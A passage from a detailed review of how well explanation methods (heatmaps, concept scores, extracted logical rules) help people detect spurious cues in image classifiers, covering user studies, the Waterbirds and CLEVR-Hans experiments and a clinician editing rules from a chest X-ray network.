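The paper concludes that no explanation led uninformed participants, who had not heard about spurious cues, to reject the faulty network conclusively, and that among informed participants only those with TCAV scores rejected it. The medians fit that conclusion, since the only one below the midpoint is the 2 from informed readers of TCAV scores. Among uninformed participants, all three explanations still lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, and the paper marks all three results as significant. The drop for influential training images looks like general caution, because participants who saw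 them also gave the sound network a median rating of 3. Readers of heatmaps and TCAV scores gave the sound network a 4, so they did distinguish the two networks to some extent.

A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone noticed a cue. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo's participants may likewise have noticed the cue and recommended the network anyway.

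### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt and colleagues instead asked people directly which attributes a network used. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs sits further in on a "Peeky" and further out on a "Stretchy". When the legs were in between and did not show the class, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. When the legs did show the class, they gave most Peekies cube-like blocks and most Stretchies rounder ones. Background colour and posture had no relation to the class.

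The researchers controlled the generator, so they could change one attribute at a time and observe how the trained network responded. Changing the legs reversed its prediction in 41.7% of cases, the colour in 7.1%, the block shape in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%. Changing the background did not move the score in a consistent direction, so the correct answer for the background was "irrelevant", although the difference between it and block shape is fairly small.

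They recruited 240 online participants with academic degrees, trained them with videos, tested their understanding, and kept 192 after checking their written answers. Each person saw one type of explanation. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score, with no information about its inner workings. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a picture that the network scores differently. The network in this study could run backwards, from features to picture, so the researchers produced counterfactuals by shifting the features $\varphi(x)$ along the weights $w$ of the final layer and inverting the result:

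$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)$$

The third group saw concepts that a program had found in one layer, each illustrated by five pictures with the relevant region highlighted. The table gives the share of participants who correctly judged each attribute relevant or irrelevant, where guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | Used by the network | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Discovered concepts |
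|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All attributes | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures, though they helped people find the colour cue. They also misled 12 participants, who saw that the altered pictures had very slightly different backgrounds and concluded that the background mattered.

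People who saw concepts did worse than chance, and their written answers show why. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and by itself, but the highlighting covered the whole animal, where colour, shape and legs overlap. One participant wrote that the cause could be "color, shape or rotation". The five concepts that the researchers chose were also only weakly correlated with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34). The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of discovering and displaying concepts than against TCAV, which would have let a user test "blue" by name.

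Some participants in all three groups reasoned that colour could not matter because some Peekies were red, and most who reasoned this way missed the colour cue. No display can fully prevent this mistake. A spurious cue nearly always has exceptions, such as the waterbirds in forests, so readers have to think in terms of tendencies.

### When people see the cue and do not object

Even a reader who sees that a classifier uses the background may not regard it as a fault. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated classification of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They explained each classification with five other pictures that supposedly activated the classifier in a similar way. If the classifier used a feature, all five pictures shared it with the photograph; otherwise, the feature varied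 among them. People who name a filter from the ten images that activate it most strongly, as Townsend and colleagues did, interpret pictures in much the same way.

Participants rated the classifier from 0 to 100. The average rating was 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same in the five pictures and 48.5 when it varied, which makes sense because distance matters for danger. The background does not, so the classifier should get a higher rating when the background varies, since this suggests that the classifier ignores it. But the average was 55.0 with a constant background and 53.6 with a varied one, which was not a significant difference. Only five of the 59 participants preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred constant ones. All participants had been warned in a video that overly similar pictures raise doubts about whether the classifier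 will cope with new images.

An earlier study by Müller, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found that participants preferred precise concepts and did not distinguish useful generalisations from wrong ones. Both studies used simulated classifiers, and asking people how well the classifier did on one picture may not prompt them to think about other places. Müller and Klausing note that in earlier studies where concepts helped people find biases, the cue was usually easy to isolate, such as a watermark. A background that recurs in five pictures along with everything else is much harder to notice.

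Clear instructions may help people spot spurious concepts. In the user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants review the concepts used by two models designed to be interpretable. The instructions describe the example of the wolf in the snow and ask participants to mark any concept that seems irrelevant or lies outside the object. For one of the models, the researchers added potentially spurious concepts to the list in advance. Such a study can show whether people remove bad concepts when asked to, but not whether they would have suspected them without prompting.

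### Confirming a suspected cue

Defenders of heatmaps can accept most of these results and still argue that heatmaps work for confirming a visible cue that someone already suspects. The husky experiments and the top row of the tag table support this argument. Adebayo and colleagues themselves recommend heatmaps, TCAV and training-image rankings for this use.

The false alarms weaken this reply. Since a sound network's heatmap can also highlight the tag, somebody has to add or remove the tag and see whether the network's answer changes. That test settles the matter without a heatmap. A heatmap can raise the suspicion in the first place, as it did when DeGrave and colleagues noticed the markers on their X-rays before swapping them. *RoentMod* acknowledges that heatmaps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, but notes that experts must go through large sets of maps to find them.

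*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) offers a way to shorten that search without naming a cue first. It breaks a network's responses to image patches into a small number of recurring patterns, then examines the images that the network got wrong. If the network labels a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, backpropagation shows which patterns would have to become stronger to correct the answer, and water is probably among them. For a landbird on a lake mislabeled as a waterbird, water would have to become weaker. Patterns that behave this way go to the top of a list for a person to inspect. The method requires class labels but no labels for the cue. It also relies on the network's mistakes, so it would be unlikely to flag water if every waterbird in the images were on water.

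### From lay readers and artificial tags to experts

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular clinicians, distinguishes such simplified experiments from tests in which domain experts perform real tasks. Lay participants are suitable for testing whether people can read a display, because telling from a heatmap whether a network used the caption or the cab requires no expert knowledge. Interpreting a highlighted collarbone takes medical training, so lay participants cannot show what a radiologist would make of it.

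Artificial tags have a similar limitation. They make the correct answer known, but they have sharp edges and a fixed place and obviously do not belong to the anatomy. Cues in real medical images can be diffuse, like a scanner's contrast, or plausibly belong in the image, like a chest tube. An explanation method that fails to reveal a tag would probably do no better with these cues, but success with a tag is little evidence that it would reveal them.

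In an experiment described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, using case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without a model, they were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also showed them models with planted faults, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. That model's heatmaps highlighted bone, which reveals age, rather than the lungs.

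Faulty predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, knowledge that lay participants lack, and the cue was clearly visible. But the study measured diagnoses, so some clinicians may have noticed the odd heatmap and still let the prediction influence them. They were also not specialists in reading X-rays, and nobody had told them to look for a particular fault.

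Specialists may be harder to mislead, but there is little good evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. Adding the heatmaps did not improve accuracy significantly. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists found the heatmaps of a model for a muscle disease too broad and generic. Five fully distrusted the model and two leaned towards distrust. Neither study planted a cue, so it is unclear whether the radiologists' distrust was justified.

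In a small example of an expert working with named concepts, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and showed a doctor the results. For the mild grade, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight, and the network did often grade mild cases as moderate.

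## Experiments with planted cues: logical explanations

A rule can name a cue, while a heatmap only shows where it is. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a red sports car "positive". The rule "red, therefore positive" would explain the label, provided that the rule is true of the classifier and the vocabulary for writing rules included "red".

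Two research groups have tested logical explanations on classifiers with planted cues. Both groups put a layer of named concepts between the image and the logic. ERIC and NeSyFOLD instead learn rules from a network's filters and name the filters afterwards.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One part of the model predicts concepts from the image, and another part predicts the class from the concept values alone:

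$$\text{image}\;\longrightarrow\;(c_1,c_2,\dots,c_n)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{class}$$

Training requires images with concept labels as well as class labels. CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, has labels for 312 concepts, including leg colour and belly pattern. If the model misses a bird's grey legs, a user can set that concept to 1, and the model predicts the species again.

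Everything the model uses to choose the class has to pass through the concepts, so an explanation in terms of concepts seems bound to be faithful. But a concept's value can carry information about something else, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the unit for "webbed feet" gives these scores:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| No webbed feet | 0.15 | 0.05 |

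With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is right about every bird. But its exact score also reveals the background, and the part of the model that predicts the class can use that information, even though the explanation would mention only webbed feet. As Marconato and colleagues note, researchers usually judge concepts by their accuracy, which does not detect leakage. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, although systematic mistakes could still carry some information about the background.

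A bottleneck can also lower accuracy because the listed concepts may not be enough to tell the classes apart. On the 200 bird species, a standard concept bottleneck model was right 65% of the time, compared with 88% for an unrestricted network.

### Carving interpretable experts out of a network

Those figures come from *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Their method replaces a trained network piece by piece with small models called experts. Each expert handles some of the images and uses logical rules to explain its predictions.

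The method keeps the network's internal features fixed and trains a simple classifier to detect each concept from them. If the images have no concept labels, the method learns a direction for each concept from example pictures with and without that concept, much as TCAV does. A concept may appear in the rules only if its classifier reaches 70% accuracy or AUROC on new images.

A selector then looks at an image's concept values $c$ and gives a probability $\pi^k(c)$ that expert $k$ should handle it. An image reaches expert $k$ only if the earlier experts have passed it on:

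$$P(\text{expert }k\mid c)=\pi^k(c)\prod_{i<k}\bigl(1-\pi^i(c)\bigr)$$

If the first three selectors give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability for the third expert is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378. During training, this probability determines how much the image counts for that expert. After training, the image goes to the first expert whose selector gives at least 0.5, which is again the third. Each expert must accept a minimum share of the images, such as 20% for each of the six bird experts. Otherwise, a selector could lower the loss by accepting only a few easy images.

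The experts learn mainly to imitate the network's output, with a small weight on the true labels, so like ERIC's rules, they should reproduce the network's mistakes. After training an expert, the method subtracts its output from the network's and retrains the network's last layers to predict the difference on the images that the expert does not cover. The retrained network, called the residual, is the starting point for the next expert. The process stops when the experts cover 90% of the images or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%. On the bird photographs, the experts covered 90% of the images and were right on 86% of those. Together, the experts and the final residual, which has no rules, were right on 84% of all images.

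To write a rule for one image, the method ranks the concepts by the weight the expert gives them for the predicted class. It keeps the top 1%, sets the others to zero and checks whether the expert still predicts the same class. If not, it lowers the cutoff by one percentile and tries again. The rule marks each remaining concept as present or absent and joins them with "and". Joining the rules for several images with "or" gives a description of the class. Different experts can have different rules for the same species. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert used grey legs, another a solid belly pattern and a third a multicoloured back.

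Ghosh and colleagues checked the concepts in two ways. When they set the ten most important ones to zero, the accuracy of the bird experts fell by 53%, so the experts do depend on them. This does not establish that the original network did. They also calculated a completeness score, which measures how much of the network's accuracy above chance the concepts can recover:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the network}-\text{chance}}$$

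For one of the bird networks, the top ten concepts scored 0.9. But concepts can score high even if the network uses something else. In the cows and camels example, a network that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. If its features also happen to encode the animal's shape, the concept "shape" can recover 90% accuracy, which gives a completeness of 0.40/0.45 = 0.89.

### A rule that mentions the forest

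In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied a planted cue using the Waterbirds images, where the background usually matches the type of bird. Their ResNet50 recognised 96% of waterbirds on water and 67% of those on land. They call their next steps detection, elimination and verification.

In the detection step, they extracted experts from the faulty network and read the rules. The rule for a waterbird that the network had misclassified as a landbird contained the concept "forest". A person who knows that waterbirds can stand in forests could object immediately. The papers give examples of such rules but do not report how many rules include a background, so it is hard to judge how often a reader would see one.

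To remove the shortcut, the researchers treated the background concepts as metadata, meaning recorded facts about the image that should not affect the answer. They inserted metadata normalisation layers between the convolutional layers and trained the network further. Each new layer uses regression to estimate how much of each feature the metadata can predict, then subtracts that part. If a feature averages 5 on forest images and 3 on all others, and nothing else differs, the regression attributes 2 to the forest. The layer would then reduce a value of 6 in a forest image to 4.

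To check the repair, they trained new concept classifiers on the repaired network's features and extracted new experts. These recognised 89% to 91% of waterbirds on both backgrounds, and their rules no longer included the background. However, the accuracy of the background concepts had fallen below 70%, the minimum for a concept to appear in a rule. If a background could be predicted from the network's features with 65% accuracy, the network could still make some use of it, but no rule could include it. The similar accuracies on land and water are therefore better evidence of the repair than the absence of the background from the rules.

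Ghosh and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 94.4% for the repaired network, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Their figures for the experts together with the residual, 92.1% for the worst group and 90.2% on average, are less reliable. The two cannot describe the same test, because average accuracy over groups cannot be lower than accuracy on the worst group.

Another weakness is that some images have no rules. On other datasets, the original network also did badly on these images, which are left to the final residual. In Waterbirds, the images it does badly on include waterbirds in forests, whose rules would be most likely to reveal the shortcut. Even after the repair, the experts covered a smaller share of the worst group (87%) than of all images (91%).

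### Grey cubes

A forest is at least in a different place from the bird, so a heatmap could show that the network uses it. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset in which the planted cue and the core cue are in the same place. CLEVR-Hans3 consists of computer-generated scenes with several simple objects, sorted into three classes:

| Class | Always present | Planted cue in training and validation images |
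|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is grey |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The sphere is metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A network that correctly detects a large cube and one that detects any grey cube would both produce heatmaps that highlight the cube, so the heatmaps would not distinguish them. Training a network to ignore the cube would not help either, because the cube is relevant to the correct classification.

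Their alternative has two modules. The first turns the picture into a table with a row for each object and columns for its shape, size, colour, material and position. The researchers trained this module on the original CLEVR scenes, where every object has labels for these properties. The second module predicts the class from the table. Integrated gradients, a method also used for heatmaps, then scores each entry in the table by its importance to the prediction, so the explanation can single out "grey" in the row for the large cube. Unlike NeSyFOLD, this method does not learn a rule-set, so a person has to turn the scores for single images into a general rule.

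A person corrects the model by marking which entries ought to matter. During further training, the loss includes a penalty for differences between these marks and the importance scores:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\bigl(A_{id}-e_{id}\bigr)^2$$

Here $A_{id}$ is 1 if entry $d$ should matter for image $i$ and 0 otherwise, $e_{id}$ is its importance score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If "large", "cube" and "grey" have scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 but should have 1, 1 and 0, they contribute 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.94. Training lowers this sum by making the prediction depend more on size and shape and less on colour.

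Stammer and colleagues compared this with an ordinary convolutional network, which they corrected by rewarding heatmaps that highlighted the relevant objects. They also used a larger version of the dataset with seven classes, four of which had planted cues. The planted cues predict the class in the validation images but not in the test images.

| Model | 3 classes, validation | 3 classes, test | 7 classes, validation | 7 classes, test |
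|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional network, corrected heatmaps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Table-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Table-based model, corrected explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

The table-based model also learned the shortcut, but its named concepts made the shortcut easier to correct. With three classes, correcting the table explanations raised test accuracy by nearly ten points, while correcting the heatmaps had almost no effect. With seven classes, correcting the heatmaps did help.

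In all these experiments, a program simulated the user. For the results in the table, it supplied the complete and correct rule for every class, which is much more than someone who notices something odd about grey cubes would know. Another experiment therefore gave only one instruction, that grey should never matter. Test accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that forbidding one cue can create errors in other classes, so a correction needs testing on every class.

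### Correct rules with the wrong symbols

A rule can look right and give the right answers even though its symbols do not mean what their names suggest, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. This differs from leakage, where a symbol keeps its intended meaning but also carries extra information.

Suppose a system uses the fixed rule "a bird is a waterbird if it has webbed feet or a long bill". It is trained on the correct class of each picture, but not on which birds have which feature. It could learn to label long bills "webbed feet" and webbed feet "long bill". Every answer would still be right, because swapping the two conditions in an "or" rule doesn't change the result. The mistake would appear only when somebody used these labels for another purpose, such as picking out birds with webbed feet.

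Swapping the names is one of many ways to assign the symbols that give only correct answers. A bird with neither feature must get neither symbol, or the rule would call it a waterbird. A bird with only webbed feet, only a long bill, or both features can get either symbol or both, so each of these three cases has three options. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments, only one of which is intended.

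Extra information can rule out the unintended assignments. Concept labels for one bird of each kind would leave only the intended assignment, as long as the system treats all birds with the same features alike. A second task with the same symbols, such as recognising birds that have both features, would leave four assignments, including the swap. Cropping the picture so that one detector receives only the feet and the other only the bill would prevent "webbed feet" from depending on the bill, and would again leave only the intended assignment. One can also train several copies of the system and compare them. If they give the same classes but differ on which birds have webbed feet, the class labels have not fixed the meaning of that symbol.

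This count assumes that the symbols depend only on feet and bills. If every waterbird in the training pictures is on water and every landbird on land, both symbols could detect water instead, even in a cropped picture of the feet. An expert would then approve a rule about webbed feet and bills, although the system classifies by background. The two systems with planted cues have some protection against this, because they learn their concepts from concept labels or example pictures. Stammer and colleagues, for example, used a module that had learned colours and shapes from scenes in which nobody had linked them to a class.

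### Whether the cue was already on the list

In both experiments, the system already had a name for the planted cue. Ghosh and colleagues had concept classifiers for the backgrounds used to build the dataset, and grey is one of the standard colours in CLEVR. If the list of concepts had contained only parts of birds, the rules from the faulty network could not have included the forest. They might have included whichever bird features best predicted the network's answers, and nothing in them would have looked wrong. The experiments therefore show that rules can reveal a listed cue to someone who isn't looking for it, but not that they would reveal an unlisted one. Adebayo and colleagues found much the same with concept scores, which revealed a hospital tag only when somebody tested for tags.

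Rules based on unmodified filters have a different limitation.

| Source of the symbols | What people must label before learning the rules | What happens to a cue that nobody listed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of interpretable experts | Every concept, in images or example pictures | No rule can mention it |
| Table-based model for CLEVR-Hans | The properties of every object in the scenes | No explanation can mention it |
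| Filters, as in ERIC and NeSyFOLD | Only the class of each image | It can appear in a rule, but without a name or with a wrong one |

Even if NeSyFOLD gives the wrong name to a filter for hospital tags, a person can still look at the images that activate it most strongly. A fixed list of concepts provides no such filter to inspect. But people can check the meaning of a listed concept against labels, while a filter may respond to several unrelated things.

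### Concepts from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, could supply concepts without a predefined list. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) give such a model 12 or 20 pictures, half of which follow an unknown rule, and prompt it to suggest relevant objects, properties and actions. The model then describes each picture in these terms. A search program combines the terms with "and", "or", "not" and counting, and selects the combination that classifies the most examples correctly.

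If several combinations do equally well, the search prefers those made of likelier terms. A term's probability is proportional to

$$\frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}$$

where $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ count how often it occurs in positive and negative examples, and $N_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of positive examples. If "red" occurs in eight of ten positive pictures and two of ten negative ones, its value is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If "cube" occurs in all twenty, its value is 0.5, even if the true rule is about cubes. The formula favours whatever goes along with the label, including coincidences.

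The researchers took all their scenes, including the test pictures, from the CLEVR-Hans3 set with the planted cues, so relying on grey cubes would not have lowered the score. The rules revealed cues that nobody had planted. With one model, Qwen3-VL, some rules depended on the colours red and gold. In one task, where the true rule required a small metal cube and a small metal sphere, a rule about red objects and gold metal cylinders fitted 19 of the 20 examples by chance. Removing "red" and "gold" from the available terms raised accuracy by 13.3%.

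This experiment comes closer to finding an unknown cue than the others with logical explanations discussed here. But the researchers knew the true rules, so they could easily tell that red was irrelevant. As in NeSyViT, the learned rules are the classifier, so they don't show what a convolutional network trained on the same pictures would use.

Rules are still limited to terms that the model generates and then applies. The InternVL3 models generated the terms "small" and "large" but often left size out of their descriptions of the pictures, although the true rules depended on it. One of these models reached 96% accuracy after Wüst and colleagues added functions that queried size directly, but this fix required someone to notice the omission. Newer vision-language models probably describe pictures more completely, but a cue such as traces of image compression would be hard for any model to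 describe.

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, terms for things that are not in the pictures. A language model given only the name of a class may suggest terms from its training text that describe nothing visible. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, it suggested "presence of allergic response", which nobody can see in a picture of a cell. In Concept-RuleNet, a vision-language model first lists what is visible in some training images of each class, and a language model uses these lists to write rules with up to three conditions. To classify a new image, a vision-language model scores each condition. Each rule gets the score of its lowest-scoring condition, and each class gets the score of its best rule. The system then averages the class's score with the probability that the vision-language model gives the class when asked directly.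 In one example, the direct answer gave "basophil" a probability of 0.48 and the best rule gave it 0.95, for an average of about 0.72.

Compared with using class names alone, using the training images cut invented terms by up to half and raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average. Accuracy on blood cells still stayed below 20% in the main comparison. Sinha and colleagues did not plant a cue, and parts of their design could make coincidental cues harder to find. They use the language model to discard implausible rules, which may include the ones an auditor most wants to see, such as "metal token in the corner, therefore pneumonia". They also found that taking concepts from 90 images instead of 50 lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.3% to 56.3% on satellite photographs, and attributed this to obscure and irrelevant concepts. Someone searching for shortcuts might prefer the longer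 list, because a photographer's tag would be among the obscure concepts.

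## Case reports: clinicians reviewing extracted rules

Stammer and colleagues used a program in place of a human user when they corrected their classifiers for grey cubes. Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, at City, University of London and Fujitsu, ran the most direct test with a real doctor, which *From explanation to intervention* (2024) describes most fully. One doctor reviewed the rules extracted from a chest X-ray classifier and rejected three of the five filters in them.

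### Tying filters to anatomy

Ngan and colleagues trained a VGG16 network to distinguish X-rays labelled "pleural effusion" (an abnormal build-up of fluid around the lungs) from X-rays labelled "no finding". They used 400 images for training and 80 for validation, half from each class, all from the public CheXpert collection. They left out images with artefacts and images in which medical devices hid much of the chest. Earlier audits had found classifiers using such features as shortcuts, including chest tubes and metal markers, so the doctor may have had fewer spurious cues to find than in an ordinary hospital collection.

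The group used ERIC to learn a decision tree from the last convolutional layer, with at most three conditions per rule. The tree used five filters, arbitrarily labelled ET, QN, PA, EV and OT.

To give the codes meaning, the group trained a second network to find nine regions in a chest X-ray, such as the windpipe, the outline of the heart and the two collarbones. They compared each filter's active area with each region and counted a hit if the intersection over union exceeded 0.5. They named a filter after the region it hit most often, if it hit that region in more than 70% of the training images and did not often hit more than two regions. Only 19% of the 512 filters qualified. ET matched the upper mediastinum (the space between the lungs above the heart), QN matched the heart, EV and OT both matched the right collarbone, and PA matched none of the regions.

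A region says where a filter responds but not what it responds to. For that, Ngan and colleagues used radiomics, a set of fixed formulas that measure properties such as texture and brightness in part of a medical image. They looked for the measurement that best tracked each filter's response. For QN it was joint entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)\,\log_2 p(i,j)$$

Here $p(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels $i$ and $j$. A patch of uniform white has an entropy of 0, and a patch with four equally common grey-level pairs has an entropy of 2. QN responded most strongly when the entropy around the heart was low. Effusion hides the border between heart and lung and leaves a smoother patch. Doctors call this loss of the border the silhouette sign, so QN seems to detect something that doctors also look for.

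The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the group picked the best of 93 measurements for each filter, and half of the images showed effusion. Any two quantities that differ between sick and healthy chests will be correlated in this collection, even if neither measures the other. A correlation among the healthy images alone would be more convincing.

### The doctor's edit

The doctor worked with an interface that showed the decision tree and a plot of each filter's response to every training image. Pointing at a dot in the plot brought up the X-ray with the filter's region marked. The doctor could also swap one filter for another and see how the tree and its accuracy changed.

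The paper mentions one "experienced medical professional" but does not specify whether this person was also an author. The reviewer could not connect PA, EV or OT to pleural effusion, so the group removed them. Two other filters, QT and AE, replaced them. These cover the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs, and the reviewer considered a link to effusion plausible.

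The edited rules are easy to follow. They classify a patient as healthy if the upper mediastinum looks clear and the heart's border is visible. If the upper mediastinum is obscured, they classify the patient as having an effusion when either hilum is hazy and as healthy when both are clear.

The group often quotes training-set accuracies of 94.5% for the extracted rules, 94.8% for the edited rules and 96.2% for the network. A companion paper, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2024), also gives validation results and adds a second network trained on a different sample of 400 images.

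| Classifier | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Fidelity (training images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 96.2% | 92.5% | |
| Its rules | 94.5% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Its rules after the doctor's edit | 94.8% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Second network | 96.8% | 91.3% | |
| Its rules, unedited | 95.0% | 86.3% | 97.3% |

The edited rules correctly classified one more of the 400 training images and one more of the 80 validation images than the original rules did. The edit did no visible harm, but these gains are too small to show that it helped. Fidelity fell slightly, as the edited rules disagreed with the network on about five more training images.

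That drop is small, but it points to a confusion about the purpose of the edit. The doctor changed the rules but not the network. If the network does use the collarbones, the edited rules describe it less accurately, and readers won't learn from them that it does. The edited rules make sense as a new classifier or as instructions for retraining, but not as a better explanation of the old classifier.

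The new rules are also medically debatable. *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022) lists the loss of the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, among the typical signs of effusion on an X-ray, but the edited rules do not mention this angle. The published support for the hila includes two reports from the 1970s on patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and one of the reports covers six cases. Haze at the hila may also reflect heart failure, a common cause of effusion, rather than the fluid itself. In that case, the cue would work less well at a hospital where most effusions have other causes.

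### What the rejected filters contributed

Ngan and colleagues also tested the network directly by ablating whole groups of filters. Guessing would give 50%.

| Filters left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 96.2% |
| Only those matched to a region (19%) | 94.3% |
| Only those matched to no region (81%) | 93.0% |
| A random selection of unmatched filters, as many as there are matched ones | about 78% |
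| Only those for the heart, upper mediastinum and both hila | 92.0% |
| Only those for the collarbones and costophrenic angles | 54.8% |

On average, a filter with a region carries more information than a filter without one. According to the paper's abstract, filters without a clinical meaning can be removed "without affecting model performance", and the second row supports this. But the third row shows that the filters with a region can be removed instead, with a loss of about three percentage points. Most of the relevant information is present in both sets, so the network's accuracy after losing one set reveals little about which set it was using before.

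The task is also easy. In a workshop paper, *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023), the filter ET alone classified 91.8% of the training images correctly. With ET in the tree, a reviewer could replace most of the other filters and hardly change the result. Replacing QN with another heart filter, OD, changed sensitivity from 93.0% to 92.0% and specificity from 96.5% to 97.0%. A harder task, with several lung diseases to tell apart, would better test whether a doctor's choices matter.

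### Distilling the rules into a smaller network

The workshop paper describes the edit as the middle step of a cycle. The first step extracts rules from a network, the second lets an expert change them, and the third trains a new network to follow the changed rules. The third step uses distillation, in which a student model learns to copy the answers of a teacher model. The loss is

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{labels}}+(1-\alpha)\sum_c t_c\ln\frac{t_c}{s_c}$$

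where $t_c$ and $s_c$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class $c$. If the teacher gives effusion a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the sum is 0.23. A rule-set answers only yes or no, so its probabilities are 1 and 0, and the sum becomes −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Ngan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, so that the student learned from the teacher alone.

The student network that learned from the edited rules correctly classified 93.8% of the validation images. It did about as well when its last convolutional layer had only four filters.

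This kind of distillation passes on the doctor's answers without the reasons behind them. The edited rules agree with the true labels on 94.8% of the training images, so learning from them is nearly the same as learning from the labels. The loss doesn't penalize the student for using the collarbones again if they help predict the answers. Students trained on the edited rules performed about as well as those trained on the unedited rules.

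Ngan and colleagues addressed this in the companion paper by adding a second term to the loss, which trains the student's last four filters to produce the same feature maps as the four filters in the edited rules. Students trained with and without this term both matched the teacher on 99.3% of the training images. On the validation images, the student with the term scored 92.5% and the one without it 87.5%, a difference of four images. The student also had 56.3% fewer parameters than its teacher. The rules the group extracted from the student relied on the heart and the upper mediastinum.

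Matching feature maps also allows a student to take filters from several teachers. The group replaced the first network's heart filter with each of two heart filters from the second network in turn, and both students scored 93.8% in validation. Adding the second network's windpipe filter, DH, gave 90.0%. These students learned their answers from the true labels because the group saw no sensible way to merge the outputs of two teachers trained on different images. Combining filters from different networks is possible, but it brought no visible benefit on 80 images.

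The second network's rules used three filters, DH, IB and N. The group judged all three clinically relevant, so nobody edited the rules, but they were the least accurate in the study on the validation images. The 2022 paper also presents effusion rules with the same three filters, almost certainly from the same network. DH stood for blunting of the costophrenic angle in that paper. Two years later, after the method for naming filters changed, it stood for the windpipe, which is a different part of the chest, though a doctor could accept either name.

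### A filter for greyness

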